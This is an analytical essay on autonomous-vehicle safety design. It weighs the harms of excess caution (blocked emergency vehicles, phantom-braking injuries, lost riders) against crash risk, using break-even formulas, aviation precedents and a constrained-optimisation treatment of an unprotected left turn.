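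Even a car with perfect judgement would still be hit from behind by inattentive drivers while it waited at red lights. Rear-end crashes should therefore fall less than other kinds, and the published figures can't show how many came from needless braking. An operator could find out from its logs by checking the car's speed over the ten seconds before each crash and what the car was reacting to. A car that had been standing in a queue for eight seconds was not at fault, but one that braked at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag probably caused the crash, even if the police blamed the other driver.

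The logs are better than the operators' written accounts. When Jang had a language model read those accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car was the one that struck.

### Blocked streets and emergency vehicles

A stationary car can do harm by blocking other vehicles. The clearest records come from San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, when many Waymos stopped at dark traffic signals. According to SFMTA, dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after calling for help. Waymos also blocked seven of the city's transit vehicles, one of which ran 41 minutes late.

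Clearing a single car can take several steps even on an ordinary day. The city's fire department says its crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away, which leaves one fewer person to fight the fire.

In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on 1 March 2026 as crews responded to a shooting in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. The ambulance found another route, and a police officer drove the car into a garage less than two minutes after arriving, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). The head of the local ambulance service said that crews had reached the scene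 within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the blockage affected any patient. The blockage delayed the ambulance but probably didn't delay patients' care, because other crews were already there.

Officials in both cities say the problem has grown. In a private meeting with federal regulators in March 2026, they complained of frozen cars and "backsliding" on things that had improved, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The complaint is hard to check without knowing how many more cars were on the streets by then. Waymo told WIRED that it had changed some internal policies and trained more first responders since the power cut, and San Francisco's emergency department called its talks with the company productive.

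*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from public records, lawsuits and videos. In one lawsuit, a cyclist says she suffered brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but rides are the wrong denominator for measuring harm to people who aren't passengers. When a Waymo blocks an ambulance, for example, the harm depends on how long the car stands there and who is behind it.

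In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines would give companies a reason to care about these delays, though a flat fine per incident would penalise a 40-second delay as much as a 40-minute one.

### Stops from caution and stops from faults

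Faults can also block streets. On the night of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected and that the police blamed a "system failure". According to EVMagz, customer service staff told local media that the network was at fault, but Baidu itself had not yet explained the cause.

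Some of the cars stopped on elevated highways. The police reported no injuries, but a journalist quoted by ForkLog described crashes on highways and passengers stuck in their cars for more than an hour. One of these passengers took half an hour to reach customer support.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars stopped because a safety objective made them too cautious. Giving progress more weight would not have helped, but a better fallback, such as driving slowly to the next exit before stopping, might have if the cars could still steer.

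Several Waymos needed towing after San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations that summer because, by the company's account, their batteries had died in heavy traffic (KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*). That was a failure of planning, while the stops for confirmation during the power cut are closer to excess caution. However, the city's records don't show whether the Waymo that blocked the ambulance was waiting for confirmation or had some other problem.

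Many cases can't be sorted. In May 2026 a woman filmed two Waymos that stayed stopped at a traffic light through ten green phases, and Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports a 50-minute wait. The video shows how long the cars blocked the road but not why. Austin's public list of 230 problems since 2023 mixes blocked traffic with collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police officers. Some of those cars were too cautious and others not cautious enough, so the total doesn't show how to change the objective.

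Jang found in crash data that when vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the automated car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars. Where two vehicles crossed paths going straight, the figures were 20 percent and 0.4 percent. Automated cars evidently stand still in places where human drivers keep moving. Some had probably stopped, sensibly, to avoid the other vehicle, and some may have been in its way.

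### Injuries without a collision

Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites workplace-safety records, obtained by TechCrunch, that show at least 24 injuries to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 in 2025, most from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason (BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*).

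Zoox's test drivers said that phantom braking was still injuring them in July 2026 and happened at almost any speed. Comparisons of crash rates don't count these injuries when there is no collision.

The figures don't give an injury rate, because nobody has published the distance these drivers covered. Test cars may also run software that the company hasn't yet approved for passengers. But a test driver is watching the road and wears a seat belt, while a passenger may be leaning forward to pick up a bag. Companies could ask passengers about pain or falls after every hard braking to find out whether the problem affects them.

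### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather the other gave way but both lose badly if neither does. The numbers below are invented. The first in each pair is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car's.

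| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The pedestrian and the car each lose 1 point by waiting and 1,000 points in a collision. Let q be the chance that the car fails to stop. A pedestrian who crosses loses 1,000q points on average, and so should cross if q is below 1 in 1,000. A human driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive, so the pedestrian usually waits. If everyone knows that the car always stops, q is zero and the pedestrian should cross every time.

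Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity and that automated cars will lose time in busy streets. If people stepped out in front of a car every 200 metres and each stop delayed it by eight seconds, a 3 km trip would take two minutes longer. He also sees a benefit, because this could make neighbourhoods better for walking. But the car's passengers may switch to human-driven cars, and a pedestrian who gets used to stepping out may one day do so in front of a driver who isn't looking.

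The prediction holds only if q is very small and pedestrians know it. The incidents that CNN collected include complaints that Waymos failed to yield to pedestrians. If such failures happen more than once in 1,000 crossings, a pedestrian with these payoffs should go back to waiting. Waymo's cars appear to be much safer for pedestrians than human drivers are, with 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, according to the company's figures. Those figures don't measure whether people now step out more often, because nobody counts the times a car stopped and nothing happened.

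*Ghost Driver* (2016), an early field experiment, found little sign that people exploited a seemingly driverless car. Rothenbücher and colleagues hid the driver in a car-seat costume and sent the car past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, but they dealt with it much as usual, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The experiment only partly tests Millard-Ball's argument, because the car was new to them and had no reputation for always stopping. A better test would film the same crossings for a year as a robotaxi fleet grows, and compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of other cars.

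### What to record

Operators should report their **struck-from-behind rate** per million kilometres, separately from crashes in which their own car hit the vehicle ahead. They should also give the car's hardest braking before each impact, how long it had been stationary and why it slowed. Large fleets now have enough mileage to settle whether other drivers hit them less often. With four times as many miles and the same ratio of 0.60, the interval that Teoh and colleagues found would narrow to about 0.46 to 0.79. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times the mileage in their study.

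When a stationary car blocks the road, the length of each stop matters more than the total minutes blocked. Suppose ten vehicles a minute arrive behind the car and none can pass. After two minutes, 20 vehicles have waited an average of one minute each, or 20 vehicle-minutes. After 20 minutes, 200 vehicles have waited an average of ten minutes each, or 2,000 vehicle-minutes. One 20-minute stop therefore causes ten times the delay of ten two-minute stops, even before counting the time the queue takes to clear. Each record also needs a location and a cause, even if the cause is "unknown". SFMTA has asked California's regulator to publish the number, duration and location of stops, which Waymo treats as confidential.

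**Delay to emergency vehicles.** The dispatch system already records when a crew leaves and arrives. It should also record when a robotaxi blocks a crew and when the first crew reaches the patient, since the Austin case shows that these can give very different impressions of the harm. Cities are better placed than operators to collect this data, though dispatchers will often be too busy to record it. Matching the positions of ambulances and stopped robotaxis afterwards would catch cases that nobody reported.

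**Hard brakings per 1,000 km.** Hard brakings are far more common than rear-end crashes, so a fleet can notice sooner if a software update has made them more frequent. At the rate in the table, another driver hits a Waymo from behind about once every 6 million km. If a fleet has one hard braking per 1,000 km, 100,000 km will give about 100 of them, enough to detect a large change. The fleet should record whether the hazard was real, because the car should brake hard for a child but not for a shadow. It should also record how close the next vehicle was, because unnecessary braking is most dangerous with a truck one second behind.

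## Calculating whether extra caution saves lives overall

A designer can check whether extra caution saves lives by comparing the risk it removes with the risk that departing riders take on elsewhere.

### The break-even point

Suppose a share a of all travel in a city uses the system, at a risk of s per kilometre, and the rest uses human-driven cars, at a risk of h. Total harm per kilometre travelled is

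a·s + (1 − a)·h + t

where t is harm to third parties that s and h leave out, such as a patient whose ambulance arrives late. Set h to 1, so that s is a fraction of the human risk, and leave t at zero for now. If the system is five times as safe as human driving (s = 0.2) and carries 30 percent of travel, total harm is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76.

A more cautious setting then halves the system's risk to 0.1. If nobody stops using the system, total harm falls to 0.73. If the system's share drops to 26.7 percent, a relative loss of only about 11 percent of its use, total harm returns to 0.76. At any lower share, the cautious setting does more harm than good.

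The threshold is low because a lost kilometre costs much more than a safer kilometre gains. Each kilometre that stays on the system becomes safer by 0.1. Each one that moves to a human-driven car becomes riskier by 0.8, which cancels the gain on eight that stayed. One in nine is 11 percent. In general, the largest share of its use that the system can lose before total harm rises is

(s − s′) / (h − s′)

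where s′ is the new, lower risk. The starting share a drops out, so a small fleet has the same threshold as a large one.

| Risk before | Risk after | Largest tolerable loss of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1% |

The acceptable loss of use shrinks as the system gets safer, because halving a small risk prevents little harm, while each trip that goes back to a human driver adds nearly the full risk of human driving. If a car is only slightly safer than a human driver, halving its risk is worth losing a large share of its trips. If it already avoids 98 percent of the harm human drivers would cause, even making it perfectly safe is not worth losing more than 2 percent of its trips.

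Harm to third parties lowers the tolerable loss further. Suppose the cautious setting also causes rear-end crashes and blocked streets that add 0.04 to the harm per kilometre travelled on the system. The net benefit of each of those kilometres falls from 0.1 to 0.06, and the tolerable loss falls from 11 to 7 percent. If the added harm reaches 0.1, the setting has no net benefit even if every rider stays.

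### What happens to the lost trips

The threshold formula uses h on the assumption that every lost trip goes to an average human-driven car. If people switch to an alternative with a different risk, r, then r replaces h. When r is at or below 0.2, the system's original risk, extra caution can't increase the overall risk, because the people who leave face no more risk than before. Someone who switches to a train with a risk of 0.05 is safer than they were in the robotaxi, and someone who stays at home has no travel risk.

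Riders will do a mixture of these things. If half the lost trips go to cars, a quarter go by train and a quarter don't happen, the average risk of the replacement is about 0.51, and the system can lose 24 percent of its use before total harm rises. But if the people who leave are mostly going home from bars, and drive at five times the average risk, it can lose only 2 percent. A company that knows how many riders it lost, but not which ones, can't tell whether total harm has risen.

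Total deaths also depend on how far people travel. Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars* describes a hypothetical case in which human drivers cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, while automated cars would kill five over the same distance. If everyone switched and travelled twice as far because being driven is pleasant, deaths would rise from seven to ten a year. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for this reason that deaths per head of population are a better long-run measure than deaths per mile.

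Deaths per head is also a flawed measure, because it falls when robotaxis are so tedious to use that people stay at home. A fleet that never moved would again score best. The calculation should therefore count cancelled trips both as harm avoided and as a loss to the people who wanted to travel.

### Child seats on aircraft

Aviation regulators have argued over this kind of calculation for decades. In the United States, children under two may fly on an adult's lap. Requiring safety seats for them would protect them in some crashes, but most families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead.

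Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, began by estimating how many lives child safety seats could save on aircraft. Children under two boarded American flights about 6.5 million times a year. At the average passenger's risk, 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of them would die each year. Thirty percent of deaths happened in crashes that anyone survived, which leaves 0.54 deaths a year that a seat might affect. Newman and his co-authors assumed that a child in a safety seat had half the other passengers' risk of dying in such a crash, and that a child without one had 2.5 times the risk of a child with one. The seats would then prevent about 0.4 deaths a year.

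They assumed a family would drive 300 extra miles for every flight it gave up. They took the national road death rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, raised it by half because these cars would be fuller than usual, then cut the result by 70 percent because the drivers would be sober parents of about 30, often on interstate highways. On those assumptions, if every family drove, there would be about 13 more road deaths a year and five to six fewer deaths in the air, a net increase of seven or eight. By their calculation, the benefit of the seats therefore disappears once 5.4 percent of families switch to driving.

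This figure is sensitive to the inputs. With 200 extra miles per flight instead of 300, about 13 percent of families could switch to driving before deaths rose. If the parents drove no more safely than the average American, the figure would be about 1 percent. For flights that replaced less than 135 miles of driving, driving was safer. Newman and colleagues didn't estimate how many families would switch, so they didn't establish whether the rule would save lives overall.

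The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, made such an estimate in *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). It estimated that the average party travelling with an infant would pay 45 percent more, and that about 14 percent of these families would drive instead, adding 6.4 billion miles of driving over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, that would cause 72 more deaths, while perhaps one infant would be saved.

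The 14 percent is an assumption. The agency assumed that a third of families would drive on trips under 500 miles, falling in steps to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 miles or more, based on how popular driving already was at each distance. Its conclusion hardly depends on these rates. If 72 extra deaths result when 14 percent of families switch to driving, one results when about 0.2 percent switch, so any larger switch would outweigh saving one infant.

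Newman and colleagues had put the threshold at 5.4 percent eight years earlier. The agency assumed longer drives and a higher death rate per mile, which explains some of the gap. Flying had also become much safer, which tightened the threshold for the same reason as in the table above. Airlines' death rate over the previous four years was 0.3 per 100 million occupants, and the agency expected seats to save one infant every 10 to 15 years rather than four every ten years.

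The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and wanted the seats made compulsory, rejected the argument. Its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) looked at three periods when Americans flew less: the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the Gulf War of 1991, and the aftermath of the 11 September attacks in 2001. Deaths in cars and light trucks fell in all three years. Between 2000 and 2002 they rose by slightly more than 1 percent, but deaths of under-fives in vehicles fell from 539 to 472. The staff found no clear relationship between people giving up flying and road deaths.

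This test was too weak to settle the matter. Seven extra deaths a year would be impossible to detect among the tens of thousands on American roads, and recessions or better car seats could easily hide a much larger effect. The board's argument about price was stronger. Airlines filled only about 73 percent of their seats in 2003, so the board saw no reason why free or discounted seats for infants would displace many paying passengers. Families who pay nothing extra have little reason to drive instead. By 2011, however, airlines were filling 83 percent of their seats, and the regulator expected most families to pay full price.

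### Airport screening

The child-seat estimates predict what families would do. For airport security, economists could observe how travellers responded, because the American government introduced checked-bag screening at different airports on different dates in 2002. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared changes in passenger numbers between airports that had started screening and airports that hadn't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all airports equally, such as the economy or a general fear of flying.

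They found that baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting their journeys at an airport by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. To check whether local conditions had caused the fall, they also looked at passengers who were only changing planes and didn't go through the new checks, and found no significant change in their numbers. For trips under 500 miles, where driving is easiest, the fall at the busiest airports was about 16 percent. Switching passenger screening from private to government staff had little effect, which suggests that travellers responded to inconvenience rather than to security as such.

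The estimate of deaths is much rougher than the estimate of lost passengers. Blalock and colleagues multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 flights per trip and by 15 road deaths for every million flights not taken, and got about 129 deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They appear to have applied the full 6 percent fall to every passenger in the quarter, although they say screening at 33 of the 50 busiest airports began on 1 January 2003. If so, 129 is closer to the number of deaths a full quarter of screening would have caused than to the number it caused in that quarter.

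The figure of 15 deaths comes from their study of driving after the 2001 attacks, later published as *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009). The paper attributes 327 road deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all, to the attacks. Their estimate deserves more weight than the safety board's raw totals because they controlled for trends, weather and road conditions, which the board had not. Still, people who avoid flying out of fear may drive further than people avoiding a queue, or on different roads.

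Nobody measured how many attacks the screening prevented, so its net effect is unknown. The study shows that extra caution can reduce use by several percent, and that the loss can be measured when a precaution is introduced in stages. Blalock and colleagues couldn't track the loss beyond early 2003, when no airports without screening remained for comparison, and they expected passengers to return as airports got faster at screening.

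### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known calculation of this kind for self-driving cars concerns when to allow them on the road. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the formula, waiting keeps *a* at zero until *s* is low.

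RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of American miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already almost perfect. They reach 80 percent of miles ten years faster but save only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most.

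Very little of this benefit comes from the cars being 10 percent safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so cars that were 10 percent safer and covered 1 percent of miles would save around 37 lives a year. Nearly all the rest comes from the cars spreading and improving sooner. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the assumptions a user of the model must make, including how widely people adopt the cars, how much more they travel, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

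Their argument relies on cars learning from miles driven on public roads. If a company could learn as much from simulation or a small test fleet, releasing cars early would do less to speed up improvement, though it would still start the slow replacement of old cars sooner. Adoption is also uncertain. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to release the cars was when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the report.

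The model was based on households buying self-driving cars from 2020, but the cars that arrived were taxis in a limited number of cities. Waymo's taxis drove 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, less than a hundredth of a percent of what Americans drive in a year. They were also far more than 10 percent safer by the available measures. Waymo therefore no longer faces the choice between 10 and 90 percent, though a newer company might.

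Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that early deployment can expose today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. This raises an ethical question however accurate the model's forecasts are. The objection has less force against RAND's scenarios, where the early cars are already slightly safer than the average driver, than against releasing cars that are still less safe.

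### Robotaxi figures in the formula

Estimates of s for Waymo vary widely. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The company itself reports 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes up to June 2026.

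These percentages differ partly because Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, while Waymo's figures here count only injury crashes of particular types. Teoh and colleagues also accounted for unreported crashes by leaving minor contacts out of Waymo's total, whereas Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Without that estimate, Waymo's reduction would fall only slightly for pedestrian crashes, to about 89 percent, but by about half for rear-end crashes, where its advantage is smallest.

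The threshold depends heavily on the value used for s. If s is 0.32, from Teoh and colleagues, a setting that halved the risk could lose 19 percent of riders before total harm rose. If s is 0.08, from Waymo's pedestrian figure, the same setting could lose only about 4 percent.

These rates are all per mile the vehicle drives, but riders replace trips, so empty miles matter too. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had nobody aboard, so each mile with a passenger took about 1.9 miles of driving. If the passenger would otherwise drive their own car, which makes no empty trips, a risk of 0.32 per vehicle mile becomes about 0.61 per passenger mile, and the tolerable loss rises from 19 to 44 percent. This correction is too large, because a crash in an empty car can't injure a passenger, and it largely disappears if the alternative is an Uber that also drives around empty. A company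 that ignores empty miles will still overestimate the harm from losing riders.

Deaths are too rare for Waymo's death rate to be measured precisely yet. Koopman and Widen cite a national average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had between three and four deaths in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had had none, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its death rate was at least 18 percent below the national average. Anyone who puts a much larger reduction in deaths into the formula is extrapolating from less serious crashes.

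Koopman and Widen also ask which human drivers make a fair comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A new robotaxi also has equipment that an average 12-year-old car lacks. They describe a hypothetical automated car that is 10 percent safer than the average vehicle only because it has automatic emergency braking, and that would be safer still if a person drove it. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking system hides the harm that the automation adds.

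That concern is right when judging the software, but the net effect on safety depends on what the rider would otherwise use. If a rider gives up on a robotaxi and drives an old car without emergency braking, h should be the old car's risk, even though that may be an unfair test of the software. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system may therefore need a different baseline from a designer deciding how cautious to make it.

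### When nobody has measured the response

Outside airports, there is little good evidence on how many people stop using a system because it is too cautious. There is plenty of data on drivers switching off assistance features, but those drivers still make the same trip in the same car. Designers can calculate the threshold exactly, but they still have to guess whether enough riders will leave to cross it.

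Blalock and colleagues checked their own result with a method that can improve the guess. They valued travellers' time at about $25 an hour, so a 30-minute delay cost $12.50. The fare and travel time for a typical flight came to $330, so the delay raised the total by 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggested that demand for flights falls by at least 1.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, which predicts a fall of about 6 percent. This is close to the fall they had measured, but they guessed the 30 minutes because they had no data on how long screening really took.

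An invented robotaxi trip with a $15 fare and 25 minutes of waiting and riding has a total cost of about $25.40, including the value of the rider's time. A two-minute delay adds 83 cents, or 3.3 percent, and would reduce use by about 5 percent. A delay of a little over four minutes would reduce use by 11 percent, the threshold in the first example. With the highest sensitivity that Blalock and colleagues cite, 2.5 instead of 1.6, a delay of less than three minutes would have the same effect.

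These figures are rough. Taxi passengers may react differently from air travellers, and some customers who respond to an airline's prices switch to another airline, which doesn't affect safety. People may also barely notice short delays. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time*, a simulation of travel after the 2001 attacks, predicted that airlines would carry 32 percent of travellers on the routes it covered if inspections took two hours, and 49 percent if they took ten minutes. It found that travellers were not much better off with ten minutes than with twenty. If robotaxi riders are similar, which nobody has tested, a few seconds' hesitation at a junction is unlikely to drive away one in nine of them, though a car that never uses freeways might.

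Even without a good forecast, the designer can use the calculation to work out how precisely to measure the loss of riders. A crude comparison is enough if the threshold is a 25 percent loss. If it is 1 percent, ordinary changes in fares and weather will make it impossible to tell whether the loss has reached the threshold, and the designer should look for a way to reduce risk that riders won't notice.

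### Whether the argument excuses weak safety work

A company that sells rides has a reason to believe that more caution would cause more deaths. Koopman reports that some advocates already describe deployment as a moral imperative. In the child-seat dispute, a prediction that people would switch to driving, based on assumed rates, helped prevent a safety rule from being adopted for years. A company could use the same reasoning to justify leaving a known fault in place because fixing it would slow the service.

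However, the argument applies only to safety measures that drive people away. A sensor that detects pedestrians sooner, or software that reads a closed lane correctly, reduces s without making the trip slower. The argument is also weakest for the companies most likely to need an excuse, those whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If a car has four fifths of the human risk, halving that risk would save at least as many lives overall even if the car lost two thirds of its riders.

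A company could get round this by exaggerating how safe its car already is. Suppose s is really 0.4 but the company claims 0.2. Halving the car's true risk would save lives overall if fewer than 25 percent of riders left, but the limit calculated from the company's claim would be 11 percent. If 15 percent would actually leave, the company would reject a change that would save lives. Whoever checks the calculation should therefore test it with a higher s than the company's estimate, as well as with a smaller loss of riders.

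A predicted loss of users can also be a reason to make a safety measure easier to accept rather than abandon it. Newman and colleagues describe an alternative to compulsory child safety seats that the aviation regulator had modelled and found far better. Airlines would let families use an empty adjacent seat without buying a ticket, so on most flights a child could travel in a safety seat without giving the family a reason to drive instead. A robotaxi company could similarly charge riders less for a slower route.

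### Who bears the remaining risk

Koopman mainly objects to adding everyone's harm together. He imagines that all cars become autonomous overnight and American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. The outcome would be a great success by the formula, but he thinks the public would rightly refuse to accept it.

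Smaller transfers of risk are more realistic. Bonnefon gives the example of a car overtaking a cyclist while a second car overtakes the first. The closer the first car passes to the cyclist, the lower the risk to its own passengers and the higher the risk to the cyclist. One such pass makes almost no difference, but if tens of thousands of cars follow the same rule, slightly more cyclists and slightly fewer passengers will be hurt each year. Bonnefon also cites a precedent for regulating such transfers. A 1996 British study estimated that bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some vehicles, caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year, and after a long process the European Union banned them.

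Koopman proposes setting several minimum requirements instead of minimising one total. Among other conditions, an autonomous car would have to be no worse overall than comparable human-driven vehicles and avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group. A European Commission report that Koopman and Widen cite goes further and recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before.

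Applying this rule strictly can lead to more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, for a net saving of 900 lives. Rejecting the car would protect those pedestrians, but a much larger number of occupants would die. Bonnefon adds that today's distribution of deaths has no special moral standing. It results from human reflexes and road design, so it is unclear why a new technology should have to preserve it. His point doesn't make shifting deaths from occupants to pedestrians acceptable, but it means that someone has to defend the chosen distribution on its merits.

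A designer can apply the formula separately to passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Suppose a cautious setting reduces annual injuries among passengers from 50 to 30 and leaves injuries among people in other vehicles at 30, but raises injuries among pedestrians and cyclists from 20 to 26. The total falls from 100 to 86, while pedestrians and cyclists suffer 30 percent more injuries. With the separate figures, the designer can look for a setting that avoids this increase and keeps most of the benefit.

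Losing riders can shift risk onto pedestrians too. If Waymo's pedestrian figures are right, each mile that a rider drives instead of taking a Waymo is about 13 times as likely to injure a pedestrian. On that evidence, Waymo has not moved risk from its passengers to people on foot. But the figures include only seven injury crashes involving Waymos, too few to break down by age or type of street, so a shift in risk towards children could go unnoticed for years.

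## Writing the objective and its limits

Extra caution can lead to deaths, but designers still need one specification that combines safety and usability to determine when a car should go. They can assign harm a penalty and weigh it against other goals, cap the allowed harm, rank safety above everything else, or define what counts as reasonable driving. The choice matters a great deal in an unprotected left turn, where a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow.

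### One turn, five settings

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) divides driving into 21 behaviours and places the heaviest safety demands on the unprotected left turn. The car has to judge the gap in oncoming traffic, watch for people on the crosswalks and stay stable through the turn, while obeying the signal and the right-of-way rules.

The example below keeps only the gap. A car waits until the oncoming traffic leaves a gap of at least T seconds. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait in seconds is

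(e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

Light traffic here means one vehicle every 5 seconds on average, and heavy traffic one every 2.5 seconds. The crash risks are invented and fall tenfold for every two seconds added to the gap.

| Shortest gap accepted | Average wait, light traffic | Average wait, heavy traffic | Crashes per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 s | 11 s | 100 |
| 7 s | 8 s | 32 s | 10 |
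| 9 s | 16 s | 80 s | 1 |
| 11 s | 29 s | 190 s | 0.1 |
| 13 s | 49 s | 438 s | 0.01 |

A longer gap always reduces the risk, so a car that only had to avoid crashes would never turn.

### A price on harm

A weighted sum adds delay and harm together in one score. For the left turn, the cost to minimise is

cW + wp

where W is the average wait, c is the value of a second, p is the probability of a crash and w is the price of a crash. Take $25 an hour for time and $30,000 for an average crash, most of which would be minor. In light traffic, waiting for a 9-second gap costs about 11 cents in time and 3 cents in risk, or 14 cents per turn. A 7-second gap costs 36 cents, nearly all of it risk, and an 11-second gap costs 21 cents, nearly all of it time. The car therefore waits for 9 seconds.

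Any price from about $6,200 to $99,000 leads to the same 9-second setting, so the designer only needs to get the price roughly right. At $300, the car accepts 5-second gaps and crashes 100 times as often. At $3 million, it requires 13-second gaps and waits three times as long. The range of workable prices is wide because the risk in this example falls steeply as the gap grows. If the risk fell more slowly, errors in the price would matter more.

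In heavy traffic, the same $30,000 price makes the car accept 7-second gaps, because waiting for a 9-second gap now takes 80 seconds on average. The risk per turn rises tenfold without anyone changing the specification. Some designers will find this sensible because the time saved is worth more than the added risk at the stated price, although the passenger saves the time and the people in the oncoming car bear part of the risk.

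Engineers usually set the price of a crash, often without stating it, when they adjust a reward by hand, as the groups that Knox and colleagues studied did. A company may prefer a low price because shorter waits mean more rides. If the company has to state the price in dollars per crash, a regulator can compare it with the values governments use when deciding which roads to improve. A regulator can't make that comparison with a weight of 50 that has no units. The price also determines the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally.

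Rare crashes make a weighted sum hard to learn from. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) notes that an accident with penalty r and probability p changes the expected reward by only −pr. When p is tiny, r must be very large to have any effect, and the scores then vary greatly between training batches. With the 9-second gap, a learner would encounter one crash in about a million turns. In a batch of 10,000 turns, that crash would add $3 to the average cost per turn, about 20 times the usual 14 cents. Most other batches would contain no crash and make the turn look safer than it is. The 2016 paper therefore keeps its hard safety limits outside the learned part of the system, in a planner that searches only for paths that satisfy them.

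### A limit on harm

A risk budget is a stated maximum of expected harm within which the system may pursue its task. The designer chooses the limit d, and the system solves

maximise U(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

where U(π) is the usability of policy π and H(π) is its expected harm. If usability means a short wait and d is one crash per million turns, the car waits for a 9-second gap in both light and heavy traffic. Nobody has to put a price on a crash, but the limit implies one.

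The Lagrangian, a standard tool for problems with constraints, makes the price visible:

L(π, λ) = U(π) − λ(H(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ penalises the policy for harm above d and rewards it for harm below d. A training algorithm can raise λ when harm exceeds the limit and lower it when harm is below the limit. If the process settles, either harm equals d or λ is zero, in which case the limit makes no difference. At the solution, λ is the usability the system would gain per unit of extra harm if the designer loosened the limit slightly.

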